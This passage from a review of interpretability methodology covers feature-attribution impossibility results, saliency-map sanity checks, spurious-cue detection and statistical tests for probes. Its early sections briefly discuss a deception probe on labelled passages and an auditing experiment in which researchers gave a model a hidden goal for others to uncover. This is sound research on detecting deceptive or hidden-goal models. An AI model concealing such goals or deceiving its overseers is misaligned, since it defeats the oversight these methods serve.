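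This adds a step to the proposal but does not defeat it. Drug trials need the same step, since researchers must choose a scale for depression before they can estimate an antidepressant's effect. Statistics can also show how much the step matters. The deception probe agreed with the labels on 180 of 200 passages. Suppose people check 100 labels and reject 10. If 10% of the 200 labels are wrong, the probe's true accuracy on those passages could be as low as 0.80, if it repeats all the labelling mistakes. It could be as high as 1.00, if the probe disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. That range is much wider than the sampling interval of 0.86 to 0.94. The 10% is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%.

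The calculation assumes that each passage has a correct label. Two laboratories that define deception differently are estimating different quantities, and data cannot show that either definition is right. Defining an interpretability task therefore includes deciding what its terms mean. Publishing the definitions at least lets others see where they differ. If a language model does the labelling, others can repeat the procedure exactly only while that model remains available.

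### Explanations for people

Human-centred researchers start from the person who receives an explanation. If a hospital refuses a patient treatment, she may want reasons she can understand and contest, even if they won't change the decision. A complete list of a network's weights would be accurate but useless to her. Understanding and trust also have several aspects, and a single score might reward whichever is easiest to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though realists, accept much of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts the recipient already has and what she wants to do, and want social scientists to help work out what makes explanations accessible.

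The proposal does not require a single quantity, however. A study can have one estimand for how well people predict what a model will do next and another for how often they follow it when it is wrong. The DeepMind team cites an experiment in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Understanding involves more than success at that task, but someone who feels they understand a model and can't predict anything about it is probably mistaken. Trust needs checking even more, because an explanation can increase people's trust whether or not the model deserves it.

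Méloux and colleagues exempt studies of what people understand, because their target is the person and not the network. Such studies still estimate something about people, so they need comparison groups and uncertainty intervals. No estimate can settle whether a hospital owes its patients reasons, but whether the reasons it gives describe what the model relied on is a factual question.

### Where exploration ends

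One reader commented on the DeepMind team's essay that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking for such plans steers researchers away from important discoveries. Requiring estimands could be even more restrictive, because researchers would have to know what they are looking for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint about benchmarks, arguing that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods, only work that beats them survives, whether or not it produces understanding.

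Free exploration can reveal flaws in a dataset. While looking through autoencoder features, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this difference, which probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoders. Their negative result therefore understates what autoencoders contributed, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can expose similar flaws.

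The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. They suggest exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then finding a proxy task on which the new insight helps. They allow researchers to choose this task after seeing their results, which risks a false positive. If a team tries ten independent tasks on which its method has no effect, and tests each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one apparent success is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$.

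Like Méloux and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues make an exception for exploration. They say success without identification may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical deployment. Deployment seems too late to draw the line, because other researchers may have relied on a finding for years by then. It is better to draw it when someone first offers the finding as a reason for others to believe or do something. From then on, the finding needs evidence other than the data that suggested it.

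Suppose a researcher searches an autoencoder with 131,000 features for ones that differ between honest and deceptive passages. At a threshold of 0.001, about 131 would pass by chance, much as voxels did in the salmon. Searching them all is fine, but before claiming that a particular feature tracks deception, the researcher should test it on new passages. There it is the only hypothesis, so it needs no correction for the others. This test requires some extra data but doesn't restrict the search.

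### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. This is an empirical claim, and it could hold for some networks but not others. It is also an empirical question whether proxy tasks on today's models predict success on later ones, and whether undirected curiosity leads to more important discoveries in the long run. The DeepMind team thinks curiosity might, but expects researchers to do plenty of such work anyway because they enjoy it.

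People's goals determine how much precision is enough, which definition of deception matters and whom an explanation is for. A company that wants to screen prompts for harmful intent may need only a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.999. But someone who wants to know how the model recognises harmful intent learns little more from that probe than that the information is present in the model.

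## Whether feature attributions answer the questions people ask of them

People who look at a feature attribution usually want to know how the model would behave if the input were different. A rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would raise her score, a problem researchers call *algorithmic recourse*. A hospital asks whether a classifier's output would change if someone removed the watermark from an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain criteria for joining a cancer trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But in general, raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and changing a feature with a zero attribution may still change the output.

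### Two models with the same attribution

Take a model with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is $f_A(t)=t$. Model B climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1:

$$f_B(t)=\begin{cases}4t & t\le 0.5\\ 3-2t & t>0.5.\end{cases}$$

A complete method must give both models an attribution of 1, because the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input and there is only one feature. Integrated Gradients computes this by averaging the slope along the path. The slope is always 1 for model A, while for model B it is 4 on the first half of the path and −2 on the second, which also averages to 1.

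At the input, however, the slope is +1 for model A and −2 for model B. Someone who takes the positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output would be right about model A and wrong about model B. A zero attribution can mislead in the same way. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at the input, the attribution is 0, although the slope there is −2.

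### From the example to a theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near the input (for example, its output rises with the feature), and the alternative is that it behaves in another (its output falls). The user sees the attribution $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. *Specificity* is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is a worst case over the models $\mathcal{F}_0$ or $\mathcal{F}_1$ that fit the hypothesis:

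$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $r$ has a sensitivity of $r$ and a specificity of $1-r$, which add up to 1.

Now suppose a rule rejects with probability $r$ whenever the attribution is 1. It is right about model A with probability $1-r$ and about model B with probability $r$, so its specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1 either. One pair of models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour is enough to make any rule no better than guessing in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair always exists under four conditions:

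- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.
- *A baseline that reaches further than the question.* The question concerns values of the feature within $\delta$ of $x_j$, and the baseline distribution puts some weight outside that interval.
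- *Richness.* The class of possible models includes every function that has the behaviour in question inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. Moderately large neural networks with ReLU units meet the fourth because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet the fourth, and their attributions do reveal the slope.

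To see why the conditions are enough, choose any behaviour inside the interval and any number $\phi$. Build a model that depends only on feature $j$ and behaves as chosen inside the interval. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. The first term depends only on the chosen behaviour, but the second also depends on what the model does outside the interval. There we can tilt the function up or down until the attribution equals $\phi$. Any local behaviour can therefore go with any attribution, and for every rule

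$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}.$$

Two corollaries apply this result to practical questions. For recourse, the null hypothesis is that the average output is higher when the feature is somewhat above its current value than when somewhat below. For spurious features, the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same as the feature moves by up to $\delta$, and the alternative is that the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. In both cases, a user with only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

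The theorem covers features that can take many values, so it does not strictly apply to the cancer study, where each criterion is either in force or not. But a Shapley value can mislead there too. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two criteria is in force and 0 otherwise, and a trial uses both. If the baseline is a trial that uses neither, each criterion has a Shapley value of zero, because adding it first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Yet dropping either criterion from the trial would raise the output from 0 to 1.

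### How often the answers are wrong

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, starting with simple models of the form $f(t)=at^n-t$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, an input of 1, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a-1$, which is positive only if $a>2.5$. The slope at the input is $2a-1$, which is positive if $a>0.5$. The attribution and slope therefore have different signs about 30% of the time. If the baseline were the single point 0.775, whose square is also about 0.6, their signs would differ only 2% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for such models, which holds for the first baseline but not the second.

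They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (such as credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether the output was higher on average when the feature was higher, and whether the feature affected the output more than 80% of features did. They checked how well the attributions predicted these answers at 40 thresholds.

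SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input. On images, all the methods performed about as well as random guessing.

The recourse results probably understate the usefulness of Integrated Gradients somewhat. The test treated a high attribution as a sign that the output rises with the feature. But the method multiplies the average slope by $x_i-x'_i$, so a feature below its baseline gets a negative attribution even in a linear model where raising the feature would raise the output. A user who knows the baseline could correct for this. It may also be why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's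 minimum, since no feature can then be below it. The image results are limited in a different way, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people ask about whole objects or watermarks.

### Do saliency maps reveal spurious cues?

Researchers doubted saliency maps well before the theorem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. They did this for several networks, including the photograph classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for digits and clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however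 many layers were random.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers, starting from the top, and compared the new maps with the original. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the method of comparison. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ explains the outline, because it equals the image when the baseline is black. In a second test, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they got over 95% of the training images right, though they could only guess on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps of digits still clearly showed the digit.

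*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since a map can depend on the weights and still not answer the question a user has about the model.

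In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a question that a hospital might ask, which is whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue the user doesn't know about. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of images in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs, and compared models that relied on the cue with models that did not. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to images the model had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class. For models that did not rely on it, the figure was below 10%.

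The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
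| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but for the dog images they highlighted it almost as much when the model did not. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. For a model that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such cues. The only median low enough to count as a rejection was 2, from participants who had received a warning and saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues.

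A saliency map cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image, even when its absence explains the prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM maps of these images could not show why, but tracing the predictions back to influential training images did.

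*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment that separated the presence of a cue from its usefulness. It used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, in three versions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The AUROC of classifiers trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative, which shows that they used it.

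Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the classifier was trained on. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two versions, whether the test image had the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this importance, and the version used in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge filter, which uses no model, gave similar maps.

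However, Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discarded the signs that had distinguished trained networks from random ones in 2018. Responding to an uninformative watermark may also help a classifier, for example by letting it correct for the brightness the watermark adds to the fur underneath. The map would then correctly show that the output depends on those pixels, but it would be a mistake to infer that the classifier uses the watermark as a clue to the label.

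### When methods disagree

Bordt and colleagues used the disagreement among attribution methods as evidence that the methods do not formalise a single concept. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured the extent of this disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered it in their work. Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, but LIME and SHAP, which scored larger regions, had a correlation of 0.90. When asked how they resolve such conflicts, practitioners gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know in 86% of their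 answers.

The methods compute different quantities, so much of this disagreement is expected. Sarpong and Commey consider a disagreement informative only if the methods use the same baseline and share the other choices that define what they compute.

Agreement between methods also does little to guarantee that they are right, since any two complete methods will agree on model B. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two simpler methods on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then intervened on those features. The methods' agreement with each other did not track their agreement with the measured effects. Standard benchmarks can't easily settle which method is best either. Common benchmarks delete or insert the highest-scoring features and measure the change in output, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025)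 shows that which method scores best depends on what replaces the deleted features.

A single method can also rank features differently for models that predict equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports this across 24 datasets, especially between models of different types, such as trees and linear models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 datasets when the same type of model was retrained. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next a model that relies mainly on the ratio. SHAP could be right about both models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, but this changes the estimand. A rejected applicant who wants to know about the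 model that rejected her would instead learn what the training procedure tends to produce.

Attribution for language models requires further choices, because each word a model generates becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 short questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. This is a reasonable answer to "What helped predict the next word?", but not to "Which part of the prompt led to this answer?" For the second question, Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt's words correlated at 0.63 with the old one. Even explaining a word's log-probability instead of its raw score changed the ranking (correlation 0.57).

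### What the theorems leave standing

The theorem allows for every model in a very large class, but training may rarely produce one like model B. If outputs seldom reverse direction between the baseline and the input, a positive attribution will usually be a good guide to changing a feature that is above its baseline. This is a fair defense of attributions, but it relies on an identifying assumption about the model, as Günther and colleagues found other explanations do.

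Gradients are easier to defend because they are correct by definition for infinitesimal changes. They give +1 for model A and −2 for model B, which is what someone considering a very small change needs to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing. How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. For model B, the gradient is a perfect guide down to $t=0.5$ but useless below that, and this threshold cannot be worked out from the value −2.

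SHAP is better suited to explaining why a prediction differs from a baseline. If a lender wants to know why one applicant's score is 30 points above the average, SHAP divides those 30 points among her income, savings and other features under a stated rule. For models A and B, an attribution of 1 correctly measures how much of the difference from the baseline belongs to the feature, but it doesn't show what would happen next.

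The theorem does not cover methods that lack one of the properties it assumes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that is neither complete nor linear. Integrated Gradients can also lose completeness. Nguyen tested it on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline. The sum of the attributions typically differed from the total change in output by 47% to 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps.

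But a method can avoid the theorem and still be unreliable. If a model jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0.5$ and is flat everywhere else, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the feature that caused the whole change. A method that isn't complete may still be useful for a particular purpose. In Nguyen's experiment, the attributions picked out influential words better than a random ranking for 91% of the generated words, as judged by deleting the top-ranked words and rescoring the answer.

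### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know what a model would output for a different input can usually run it on that input. Evaluating models A and B at 1.1 gives 1.1 and 0.8, which shows whether a small increase helps. Clark and colleagues had every test image with and without the watermark, so the difference between a classifier's two outputs measures the effect of adding it. Running the model gives the effect of the specific change in question, without having to infer it from a summary that also depends on a distant baseline.

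Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries are enough when the model's output can't change too steeply. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an output change of at least 0.01 as the feature moves by up to 0.05. Any such change must affect the output over at least 0.01 of the feature's range, so five evenly spaced queries will find it. For ten features that may all change at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect the change over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching roughly 200 million for 20 features.

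These figures are for a user who knows almost nothing about the model or the cue. A hospital that already suspects a watermark can remove the whole watermark at once and needs only two queries per image, though it must still choose what to put in its place, and a poor replacement could affect the output. Direct queries become impractical when nobody knows what to look for, when many features matter only in combination, or when each run of the model is slow or expensive. In contrast, one backward pass gives a gradient score for each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical colour image.

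Attributions may therefore be useful for deciding which queries to make. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises saliency maps from many images by the objects and regions they highlight, and reports finding shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A developer could then check each suspected shortcut with direct queries.

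## Whether a probe shows what a model uses

Changing an input and running the model again shows how the output depends on the input, but not what the model computes in between. Probes seem better suited to showing this because they read the activations directly. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. We might conclude that the activations contain this information, that the model computed it, or that the model uses it to predict words. These conclusions are about different estimands, and papers on probes often confuse them.

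| Estimand | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | How well can a probe predict the label from the activations? | $A(h)$ |
| Gain | How much does the trained model add to what its input already carries? | $A(h)-A(h_0)$ |
| Use | How much does behaviour change if someone removes the information? | $\mathbb{E}[m(h)]-\mathbb{E}[m(h^{\neg z})]$ |

Here $A(h)$ is the accuracy that the best probe of a chosen type reaches on new examples. The baseline activations $h_0$ might come from a network with random weights. The activations $h^{\neg z}$ are what remains after removing the information about the label $z$, and $m$ measures the model's behaviour, such as how often it predicts the right word.

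### Reading a label or learning it

A probe with enough capacity might learn to label words itself instead of reading the labels from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

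On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8% right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but it doesn't show that the probe did so.

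Random tags are also easier to learn when the activations make words easy to tell apart, so a probe's score on them doesn't depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but another test had suggested the opposite.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a label and learning it. They define decodability as mutual information,

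$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

which is how much the activations $R$ reduce our uncertainty about the label $T$. A better probe gives a closer lower bound on this quantity, so they recommend using the best probe available, however complex.

Under this definition, BERT's activations almost certainly contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. BERT computes them from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the label. No information is lost either, because different sentences almost certainly produce different activations. The same would be true of almost any random network.

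Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure the gain over a *control function*, such as one that keeps each word but discards its context. They estimated that BERT's activations contained more information about parts of speech than the words alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, the gain was positive in every language but at most 12%.

Training can, however, make information easier to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain the probe after every batch. If there are $K$ possible labels,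 $S$ batches and $m_1$ examples in the first batch, the total length in bits is

$$L=m_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\in\text{batch }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)},$$

where $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$, and $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label of example $j$. The code is short if the probe learns quickly.

A probe for parts of speech got 97.8% right on the first layer of ELMo and 95.7% right on a version with random weights everywhere except in the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each word before the model considers its context. The difference is clearer in the code lengths (192 and 294 kilobits) and the error rates (2.2% and 4.3%). The embeddings alone required 462 kilobits, so more than half of the saving came from random layers, probably because even those mix in information about neighbouring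 words.

### Information that a model has but may not need

A model can also contain information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same type of model was trained on an equal number of ordinary sentences.

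Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that a model can encode tense even if learning it didn't help in training, but they don't show that the model makes no use of tense. A model trained only on past-tense sentences might still produce different outputs for present-tense ones. Testing this requires changing the tense information inside the model and checking whether its outputs change.

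In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) do this by training a linear probe, removing from the activations the directions it relies on, and training another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how well the model predicts words from the altered activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. The table shows some of their results for BERT's final layer.

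| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can decode both parts of speech and phrase starts, but only removing parts of speech harms word prediction. Grammatical relations seem to matter most, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that they are important, but the experiment can hardly show how important they are. Removing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so there was little accuracy left for the loss of grammatical relations itself to reduce.

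Across six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property (0.085). Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since the result is compatible with true correlations from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The phrase-start result is a better counterexample to the idea that a model must use any information a probe can decode.

Even that result applies only to the final layer and to information that a linear probe can find. Earlier layers may already have used the phrase starts. In these tests, the input also included the word BERT was predicting. When a mask hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The model may use phrase starts slightly to predict a hidden word from context.

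### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the question of gain into a hypothesis test. Researchers compute a statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks, training a new probe on each, to get $T^{(1)}_{\text{null}},\dots,T^{(B)}_{\text{null}}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

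where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the random network does at least as well as the trained one and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well, for example, $\hat p=4/101\approx0.04$. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold for any $B$.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 texts from film reviews and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on copies of BERT whose weights were all random. BERT's advantage over these copies did grow in the later layers.

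For parts of speech, they used 500 sentences and the same kind of random copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. This result would be more convincing with more random networks. BERT has 12 layers, so a simple correction for testing all of them would require a p-value of at most $0.05/12\approx0.0042$, but 100 random networks can't give one below 0.0099. At least 239 would be needed.

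The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model pythia-160m. This time the null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning they explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the advantage was significant, at about 25 standard deviations.

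The gap of 25 standard deviations is large mostly because the random networks differed so little from one another. The improvement in $R^2$ was small, and it was measured against a baseline that had fallen to 0.38. A final layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 could therefore pass the test even though location would be harder to decode from it than from the embeddings, whose $R^2$ was 0.45. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain, but that conclusion also requires a comparison with the embeddings.

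#### What it means to fail

The probes decoded sentiment from BERT's activations well above chance, so BERT's failure on sentiment does not show that the activations lack information about it. Random layers preserve much of the information about individual words, so a probe on a random network can also learn that "dreadful" signals negative sentiment. There was no significant evidence that training had made sentiment easier to decode with this probe and this amount of data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a useful contrast would be a label that a linear probe can't decode from the words alone.

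A model may use information even if a probe decodes it no better from the trained network than from one with random weights. The identity of the current word, for example, is easy to decode from its embedding and probably survives many random layers, so training might produce no gain. Yet a language model could hardly predict the next word without using the words it has just read. A gain doesn't establish use either, because training can make a label easier to decode as a side effect of learning something else.

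#### Which null model to choose

The sentiment and location experiments used different null models, so they tested different things. Random embeddings remove whatever training put into the word vectors, whereas the location experiment treated those vectors as part of the input.

| Comparison | What a better result suggests |
|---|---|
| Same activations, shuffled labels | The activations predict the label at all. |
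| Same activations, a random label for each word | The probe does more than memorise words. |
| All weights random | Training made the label easier to decode. |
| Trained embeddings, later layers random | Training the later layers made it easier. |
| A partly trained copy | Later training made it easier. |
| Another trained model, same prompts | The model contains more than the other one gets from reading the prompt. |

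*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe for estimating mutual information. The choice still matters to someone who wants to know what training contributed, because shuffling the labels leaves the trained network in place.

Méloux and colleagues suggest random rotations as a null model that takes little compute. These rotations are useful for testing claims about particular neurons, but not for testing whether a linear probe can decode a label, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions.

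A weak null model can make a result look stronger than it is. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which kind of response a 70-billion-parameter model will give. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 0.866, higher than in any of 200 runs with shuffled labels. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that only processed the same prompts reached 0.72, because the prompts differed in how ambiguous they were. Only the remaining 14 points or so could reflect something specific to the larger model, and some of those may come from its encoding the prompt in more detail.

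*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC than the second control, by about 0.28 on average for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detect something besides position.

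Current models can clearly outperform random networks on some tasks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores for finding meaningful features in individual dimensions, where 0.5 is chance. The trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 and a random version scored 0.608. The paper attributes the random version's above-chance score to similarities between word embeddings that survive random layers. The gap between the two scores is large, but the paper reports only one random seed, so $B=1$ and the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. More seeds would show how much the random score varies.

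### Why a good probe can be a bad way to steer

A common way to test whether a language model uses what a probe finds is to steer the model along the probe's weight vector. This can fail even if the model uses the concept. Suppose a concept raises one activation, $h_1$, by 1 on average and leaves another, $h_2$, unchanged. Both also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear probe computes $h_1-0.9h_2$, because subtracting $h_2$ cancels most of the unrelated variation in $h_1$. Its AUROC is about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for $h_1$ alone. But steering along the probe's weight vector lowers $h_2$ as well as raising $h_1$, whereas the concept itself leaves $h_2$ unchanged.

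Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

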